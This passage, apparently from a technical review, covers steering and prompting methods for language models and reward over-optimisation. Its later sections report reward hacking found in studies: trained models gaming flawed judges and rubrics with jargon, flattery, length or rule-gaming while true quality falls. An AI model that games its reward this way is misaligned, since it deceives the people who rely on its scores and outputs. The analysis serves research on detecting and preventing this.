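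In the Qwen3 family, coverage rose with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration on formality mostly stopped improving at about 4 billion. Without examples, even the largest model missed the requested value by 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for a random guess. These models are small by current standards, so I expect the best current ones to do better on such simple tasks, but nobody has shown this with this test.

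### What no prompt or prefix can do

Testing a sample of settings can only show that a value is hard to find, but a proof can show that no setting reaches it. The simplest proof is to count the reachable values. Under greedy decoding, each prompt gives one text, so ten prompts reach at most ten values. With random sampling, each prompt gives a distribution of texts, so the share of reviews that name the waiter can still take at most ten values. A steering vector has an adjustable strength, so it can change that share continuously. Alternating between prompts can also give intermediate values. If 20% of the reviews from one prompt name the waiter and 80% from another do, using each prompt half the time gives 50%.

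Trained prefixes escape the count because they are continuous, but attention limits them in another way. A prefix adds terms to the weighted average that attention computes for each token, so the output becomes

(1 − a) · o + a · v

where o is the output without the prefix, v is the average value of the prefix tokens and a is the share of attention they receive. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the effect in these terms, as a reweighting of the original output plus a bias that depends on the token. Within that layer, the prefix can't change how a token divides the rest of its attention among the real tokens.

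*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a one-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot perform some tasks, however many prompt tokens one trains. The proof uses a dataset in which two examples share a token. In a similar case, suppose two inputs end in the same token, attention returns 0 for one and 1 for the other, and the task is to swap these outputs. If a prefix with value v takes the same share a of the attention in both cases, the outputs become av and (1 − a) + av. The second stays larger unless the prefix takes all the attention, which makes them equal. A change to the weights could swap them easily.

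It is unclear how much this matters for a model with dozens of layers, because once the first layer's outputs have shifted, later layers compute different attention weights from them. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* found that prefixes changed the attention patterns of large models considerably but still performed badly, so it looks for another cause. One possible cause is the prefix's length. If every token received equal attention, a 10-token prefix would supply half the output for a 10-token input and 1% of it for a 990-token input. A longer prefix has more influence but leaves less room for the input.

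Pretraining also limits what a prefix can do. Genewein and colleagues trained networks to predict flips of coins with every possible bias, and no prefix could then prepare them for a mixture of two coins. If one coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 80%, the correct probability of heads after a long run of heads levels off at 80%, but a predictor that allows for every bias keeps moving towards 100%. A prefix can't correct this because it changes the network's starting state but not the weights, which determine how the network updates that state. Retraining can also change the update rule.

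### Preference and utility

GenCtrl would accept a garbled story as long as its formality score was right. To see what control costs, one needs a second measurement. Xu and colleagues take both from a pair of answers to the same prompt, y₊ with the wanted property and y₋ without it:

preference log-odds = ln( p(y₊ | x) / p(y₋ | x) )

utility log-odds = ln( S / (1 − S) ), where S = p(y₊ | x) + p(y₋ | x)

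Suppose a model gives a short positive review a probability of 3% and its negative counterpart 1%. The preference log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and the utility log-odds are ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ −3.18. If steering changes the probabilities to 1.8% and 0.2%, the preference log-odds rise to 2.20 and the utility log-odds fall to −3.89.

These formulas assume that the probability of an answer is the product of two independent factors, the chance that the model does the task properly and the chance that it leans the desired way. Any two probabilities can be split into their sum and their shares of it, so this step is always valid arithmetic, but the formulas also assume that the sum measures competence. A model that learned to write different and better reviews would give the two original answers less probability, and its measured utility would fall. The sum also doesn't measure changes in the rest of the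 distribution, so utility could stay the same while the KL divergence from the base model grew.

Xu and colleagues varied the strength m of steering vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found similar curves for all three methods. Preference first grows linearly with m, then its curve bends and levels off. Utility is highest near m = 0 and declines in both directions before levelling off.

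Their explanation is that ordinary text keeps a layer's activations within a limited region, and that later layers handle activations outside it badly. They multiply the linear effect of steering by a validity factor D, which shrinks as the activations leave the region:

preference = (a₀ + a₁m) D(m) + c

utility = c₁D(m) + c₂

D(m) = ( 1 + (m − m₀)²/L )^(−k)

The constants m₀, L and k take separate values for positive and negative m, and D can differ between the two curves. As an illustration, take a₀ = −1, a₁ = 1, c = 0, c₁ = 6, c₂ = −3, m₀ = 0, L = 25 and k = 1:

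| Strength m | Validity D | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.8 | −1.8 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.1 | −2.6 |

The first two units of strength raise preference by nearly 2 points and lower utility by less than 1 point. Beyond about m = 5, both decline.

The formulas explain more than 95% of the variance in most settings, but a close fit is easier to achieve because the preference curve has nine adjustable constants and the data are smooth. Prediction is a harder test. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training examples and applied them unchanged to new ones, the utility curves for vectors and LoRA mostly still fit. The preference curves did worse on AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers. They explained 65% to 75% of the variance for vectors in Gemma,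 and for direct weight changes they predicted less accurately than a flat line at the average would have. The formulas describe the shape of the trade-off, but they aren't reliable for choosing which strength to use.

### Too much strength

The wanted property itself also declines in tests that score actual outputs. PASTA makes a model attend more to chosen parts of the prompt by reducing its attention to the rest. Miehling and colleagues applied it to the instructions in a prompt, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and strengths from 5 to 30. Beyond a strength of about 10 to 15, response quality fell further, and the model also followed the instructions less well. This is plausible, because following an instruction usually requires the rest of the prompt.

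Bas and Novak found the same rise and fall with their 50 difference-of-means vectors. The target trait peaked at a low or moderate strength, while coherence and relevance fell as strength increased. A few behaviours, mostly related to formatting, continued to benefit from stronger steering. For a vegan persona, they also varied the number of examples used to compute the vector, and more examples moved the peak to a higher strength. A strength tuned for one vector may therefore be wrong for a better vector for the same trait.

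### Training for both

Knowing the trade-off, one can train for both sides of it. The SPLIT objective of Xu and colleagues writes L₊ and L₋ for the negative log-probabilities of the two answers and minimises

w₊L₊ + w₋L₋ + g · max( 0, t − (L₋ − L₊) )

The first two terms keep both the wanted and the unwanted answer probable, because both are competent responses. The last term pushes their log-probabilities apart until the gap reaches t. The objective has no KL penalty, so it relies on training on good answers to keep the model fluent.

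They compared objectives on ten AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B. On the benchmark's harmonic-mean score, which runs from 0 to 2, the unsteered model got 0.50 and the difference of means 1.06. The trained methods scored:

| Objective | Steering vector | LoRA | Direct weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| RePS | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.62 |

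Changing the objective shifted the score for vectors by 0.2, while switching between a vector and a weight change under SPLIT shifted it by 0.03. A vector with a few thousand numbers did as well as a full change to a weight matrix, at least for working one concept into an answer. With SPLIT on Qwen2.5-7B, the vector and LoRA again scored about the same (1.65 and 1.64), and the direct weight change scored lower (1.43).

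The small gaps mean little because each score averages only 80 answers, with eight test prompts per concept. The best LoRA result beats the best vector by a total of 0.4 points across all 80. SPLIT's advantage for vectors is somewhat more convincing because it appears with both models, though on Qwen it is under 0.01.

### Adding prompts to the comparison

The table has no row for prompting, and the prompt score from the earlier AxBench results isn't comparable because those results came from different concepts, test prompts and judges. RePS vectors, for example, scored 0.892 there and 1.56 here. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, compared prompting with the other methods on the same task. Prompting scored highest on both Gemma-2-2B and 9B, and fine-tuning came second.

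The prompts in these tests are fairly elaborate. A language model writes one for each concept, and the prompts in Bao and colleagues' tests averaged 93 tokens.

Prompts don't win for every kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly responses showed each trait, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt, same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
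| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply knowledge. But the model has the knowledge, since a one-line prompt retrieves it. Steering may fail here because a constant vector is a poor cue for biographical details that differ from one question to the next.

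Steering had a small lead in the first two rows, but its responses were much less relevant and coherent. Their average relevance was 44, compared with about 80 for prompted responses, and their coherence was 49, compared with about 88. One of steering's largest gains over prompting, more than 60 points, was for hallucination. Part of that gain may be a side effect, because a model damaged by steering will make things up even when hallucination isn't the target.

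### What steering breaks

A method can harm more than relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B using eleven measures of side effects. Besides relevance and fluency, these cover general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and refusals of harmless requests. The study ran each method that has an adjustable strength at many settings, which gives a curve of side effects against success.

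No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also doing more damage on average. This comparison gives all eleven measures equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated it with a million random sets of weights. On the larger model, the result held for 99.9% of them, and for 92% when most of the weight fell on a few measures.

The prompt is "unbeaten" in that no method was better on both counts, but it isn't the best choice for everyone, because some methods can express the concept more strongly. The best of these was A-PSR, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method for imitating a prompt. At its best overall setting on the larger model, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, and the eleven measures fell by an average of 12% of their ranges.

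Yang and colleagues also report the separate ratings for 50 concepts. All the figures below are changes from the unsteered 9-billion-parameter model on English prompts, and the last column is the gain in the harmonic mean:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-line instruction | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
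| A-PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| RePS vector, one layer | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Difference of means, one layer | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full retraining (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The two prompts differ as much as many of the methods do. The fixed instruction is to include the concept even if it makes no sense, and the model apparently follows it at the expense of answering the question. A-PSR has the highest overall gain, but this depends on how much training data it has. In a separate test with 24 labelled examples per concept instead of 144, it gained 0.91, compared with 1.06 for the written prompt.

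The results for weight changes are weaker evidence. LoRA ran at only one strength, and it gained more on the smaller model (1.08) than on the larger one, which suggests that its training settings didn't suit the larger model. Full retraining covered only 20 concepts because of its cost. The ratings come from a language model whose scores correlated with people's at 0.58 in an earlier check, about as closely as the people agreed with one another (0.57).

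Side effects also grew when the language of the prompts changed. Yang and colleagues built each method from English examples and tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Testing only for the concept would have missed the added side effects on the 2-billion-parameter model, where the difference of means added as much of the concept as before (0.31 points), but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

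How much such damage matters depends on when the control is active. A vector that ruins a model's mathematics is harmless if the software applies it only to restaurant reviews, but a permanent change to the weights that causes the same loss affects every user.

### Comparing methods at equal divergence

None of these comparisons across prompts, activations and weights holds KL divergence equal, so none ranks the methods on J. The curves of Yang and colleagues come closest, because they show how strongly each method expresses the concept at a given level of side effects. The AxBench scores and the trait ratings compare methods at different levels of damage. A harmonic mean also builds in a trade-off between concept and fluency that may not match the user's β.

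Measuring the divergence would not be hard for most methods. The sample estimate K1 used in training requires only a text's probability under each of the two models, so it also works for a model with an added instruction or steering vector. Best-of-n is harder, because the probability that it returns a given text depends on all the other texts it might have drawn.

The result would be a curve of reward against divergence for each method, and the choice between methods would depend on β. Suppose a prompt reaches a reward of 0.7 at a divergence of 1 nat, and a steering vector reaches 0.9 at 5 nats. The vector adds 0.2 in reward for 4 more nats, so it has the higher J if β is below 0.05, and the prompt does if β is above 0.05.

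## What if the reward measures the wrong thing?

All the methods so far take the reward r as given. In practice, r comes from a classifier, a model trained to predict human preferences, or a language model acting as a judge, and all of these make mistakes. The true reward v(y) is the score that text y would get if the scoring were perfect.

Of the two failures that Korbak and colleagues distinguish, more training or a better search can fix a poor approximation of the target, but if the target itself is wrong they can make the results worse. Suppose the excellent review's reward of 2 is an error. The review praises dishes that the restaurant doesn't serve, and its true reward is −2. The targets computed earlier then look like this:

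| β | Average reward | Average true reward | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.55 | 0.350 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.356 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.341 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.231 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | −0.326 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −1.999 | 2.99 |

At β = 1, the true reward is 0.23, so the user would be better off with the unmodified base model, which scores 0.35. A method too weak to get near the target would do less damage than one that reached it.

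The true reward rises slightly at first. As 1/β increases from zero, the average of v changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r and v under the base model. This covariance is positive here (about 0.06) because the reward correctly ranks the decent reviews above the dull one, and these three reviews make up 95% of the output. Anyone who tested the scorer on ordinary reviews would conclude that it works.

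Even a small error in the reward can shift the target towards bad text. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the model writes a bad output 2% of the time, and that output's reward is only 0.02 higher than the best output's. At β = 0.001, the target would put almost all its probability on the bad output. But only errors that differ between texts matter, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the target unchanged.

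### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. To study it, one needs a second score that the optimisation never sees. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the small models and tracked the large one's score, the gold reward. With d = √KL(q ‖ p0), the gain in gold reward followed

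best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted for each small reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, it is gone at e² ≈ 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

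Those were GPT-3 models, but the pattern persists in newer ones. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GRPO. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness could explain a large gap between the judges' scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

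*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a much faster decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, but GRPO programs usually log the average per token. If this one did, the total for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats. By the end of training, the answers contained more citations and legal jargon, and accuracy was 43 points lower than at the start.

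Best-of-n can also do worse than no selection. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model choose among 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single answer from the base model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy was 13.1% higher than with a single answer.

Besides rising and then falling, true quality can improve throughout, decline throughout, or fall and then recover, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). The paper's theorem that best-of-n produces at most one turning point, either a peak or a trough, whatever the true reward, is too strong. Suppose texts are ranked from lowest to highest measured reward. The bottom 50% are worthless (v = 0), the next 45% are good (v = 1), the next 4.9%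 are worthless but fool the scorer, and the top 0.1% are good. The average true reward is 0.45 for n = 1, 0.75 for n = 5, 0.10 for n = 100 and almost 1 for n = 10,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the measured reward rises.

A prompt search can exploit a faulty judge too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a system for identifying defects. One change to its prompt raised the judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new prompt used wording that the judge scored highly. The system's precision did not improve.

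### Bad judges and incomplete criteria

A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separates these causes by having three frontier models check the training judge's decisions. Every 25 steps, the three models checked the criteria for which a response had just started to get credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of this new credit that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving credit when a response met only one part of a multi-part criterion.

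Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the three models used the rubric to compare answers to medical prompts, they chose the trained model's answers over the base model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the base model's answers on 78.4%. More than 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. After training, the answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A rubric for restaurant reviews would have the same defect if it gave points for naming dishes without checking whether the restaurant serves them.

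Predicting which judge will be best for training is also hard. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained models to write stories using two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the writing model with the higher peak rating from a larger reference judge. With one of the reasoning judges, the writing model's Elo rating (the kind used in chess) peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. A judge's accuracy on human stories is therefore weak evidence of how it will score the stories that training produces. The advantage of answering at once is less certain, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a follow-up with another reference judge was inconclusive.

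### How far the KL penalty protects

The KL penalty limits how often a model can produce rare texts that the scorer wrongly rates highly. Suppose one in a million of the base model's texts is of this kind. At a divergence of 0.2 nats, the trained model can produce them at most about 2% of the time, but at 3 nats the limit rises to about 26%. Many training runs reach divergences at which the penalty offers only weak protection.

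The penalty may do little more than limit how far the model moves from its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold reward depended only on that distance, so a penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

How much divergence is safe depends partly on how much data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove bounds for a simple model in which the true rewards of different texts are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a divergence of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

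σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2ρM) } )

where ρ is the share of texts that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons therefore can't support a divergence much larger than ln(ρM). Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only about 6 nats.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. The best gain from best-of-n grew almost exactly as √(ln M), although ln M fitted nearly as well. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about texts outside it, but real reward models generalise to new texts. The theory is therefore a better guide to how the limit grows than to how many nats to allow.

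### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/t² does, and light-tailed if it shrinks at least exponentially fast, as e^(−t) does.

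Suppose a model writes texts with rewards above t with probability 10/t and otherwise writes as the base model does. However large t is, these texts alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The divergence is very different in the two cases:

| t | Share of texts with reward above t | KL if heavy-tailed (1/t²) | KL if light-tailed (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
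| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the model can get a huge average reward while diverging very little from the base model. If scoring errors cause these extreme rewards, nearly all of its texts are as good as before and a tiny fraction get extreme scores by mistake, so the average true reward hardly improves. A larger β doesn't help, because the divergence can be arbitrarily small. In the light-tailed case, the same reward requires a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the true reward without limit.

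They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When one scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model, the rewards looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. However, they note that errors probably aren't independent of quality in practice, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

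A reward with an upper limit prevents this extreme failure but not ordinary over-optimisation. Rubric scores can't exceed 100%, but the models Yang and colleagues trained still got worse.

### Limiting coverage instead

Another option is to limit how much the method can multiply the probability of any text. The relevant quantity is

C(q) = Σ q(y)² / p0(y)

which is the average of q(y)/p0(y) over texts from q. Huang and colleagues call it the coverage coefficient, since it is small when the base model already covers the texts that q favours. If ε² is the reward's mean squared error on the base model's texts, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

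average of |r − v| under q ≤ √( C(q) ε² )

Best-of-n can't make any text more than n times as likely, so C is at most n and the average error is at most ε√n. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows about this fast.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small C. Suppose a faulty text has a base probability of one in a billion and a reward of 2, and all other texts have a reward of 0. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised target writes the faulty text 33% of the time. Huang and colleagues instead use a chi-squared penalty, equal to (C − 1)/2, for which the best distribution is

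q(y) = p0(y) max( 0, (r(y) − Λ)/β )

where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. At the same β, the faulty text's probability is about two in a hundred million.

With the four reviews at β = 1, the chi-squared target has an average reward of 0.90 and a true reward of 0.41. The KL-penalised target with the same average reward has a true reward of 0.26. The chi-squared penalty gives only limited protection, because at β = 0.05 or below its target puts all its probability on the faulty review.

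Huang and colleagues sample from this target with a form of rejection sampling and prove that drawing more samples can't push the true reward below a fixed level. With the weakest reward model in their mathematics test, their method's accuracy was 0.9% above the base model's, while best-of-n's was 5.6% below it. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better (13.1% to 12.4%). They chose the best β for their method but fixed n at 8,192, so a well-chosen n would have narrowed their method's lead. Neither method can find good texts that the base model almost never writes, a limitation that *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also stresses.

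### Repairing the reward and stopping early

An ensemble combines several reward models, so if one overrates a text, the others may not. Suppose a second model correctly gives the faulty review a reward of −2. At β = 1, averaging the two models' rewards raises the target's true reward from 0.23 to 0.63, and taking the lower of the two raises it to 0.70. If both models make the same mistake, the ensemble doesn't help. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, who conclude in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

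Retraining the reward model on new human feedback lets people correct the mistakes that training has exposed. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

Yang and colleagues randomly remove some of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same shortcut every time. Removing about half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. But the science run with the full rubric had peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping it there would have worked far better than training for longer with criteria removed.

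The training reward cannot be used to find the peak in true quality, because it keeps rising past that point. Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every training step. Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n in best-of-n also needs some true scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need another judge. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the model write responses, and measure how much less likely the same model is to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the reference models' score peaked. The signal shows when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

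### Thresholds and exact checks

A weighted sum of rewards always increases with the measured score, so a text scored far too high by mistake can rank first however poor it is. A threshold gives no extra credit once a text has passed. If every review must have a measured reward of at least 1, the target keeps the two decent reviews and the faulty one in their original proportions. The average measured reward is then 1.10 and the average true reward is 0.70. A weighted objective with the same average measured reward has an average true reward of only 0.06.

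This works only if the constraint applies to every text. Requiring an average reward of 1.10 leads back to the exponential formula and its true reward of 0.06. The threshold also can't be too high, because only the faulty review can pass a threshold of 2. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are independent of true quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the texts that pass become no better on average than the base model's.

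The Safe RLHF experiments described earlier offer some indirect evidence. Before training, the cost model rated 20 percentage points more of Alpaca-7B's responses as safe than GPT-4 did. The gap was 39 points after Safe RLHF, which rewards ever lower costs, and 24 points after Peng and colleagues' version, which counts the cost of every safe response as zero. We would expect the gap to grow if training had exploited the cost model's mistakes, although the cost model and GPT-4 rated responses to partly different prompts.

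Even a well-chosen threshold lets through texts that the classifier scores too highly. In the example, the faulty review still passes the threshold of 1, and its share rises from 5% to 10%. Requirements that a program can check without error, such as that a review contain forty words or be valid JSON, don't have this weakness.

Even an exact check can reward the wrong output if it is only a proxy for what the user wants. A program may pass every test and still fail on other inputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this sort of rule-gaming as the typical problem with checkable rewards, whereas models trained with language-model judges learn to flatter, praise their own answers and write at length. Similarly, a format check does not measure content. A review that repeats "wonderful" forty times meets a forty-word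 requirement, so the user still needs another reward or a human reader to judge what the review says.
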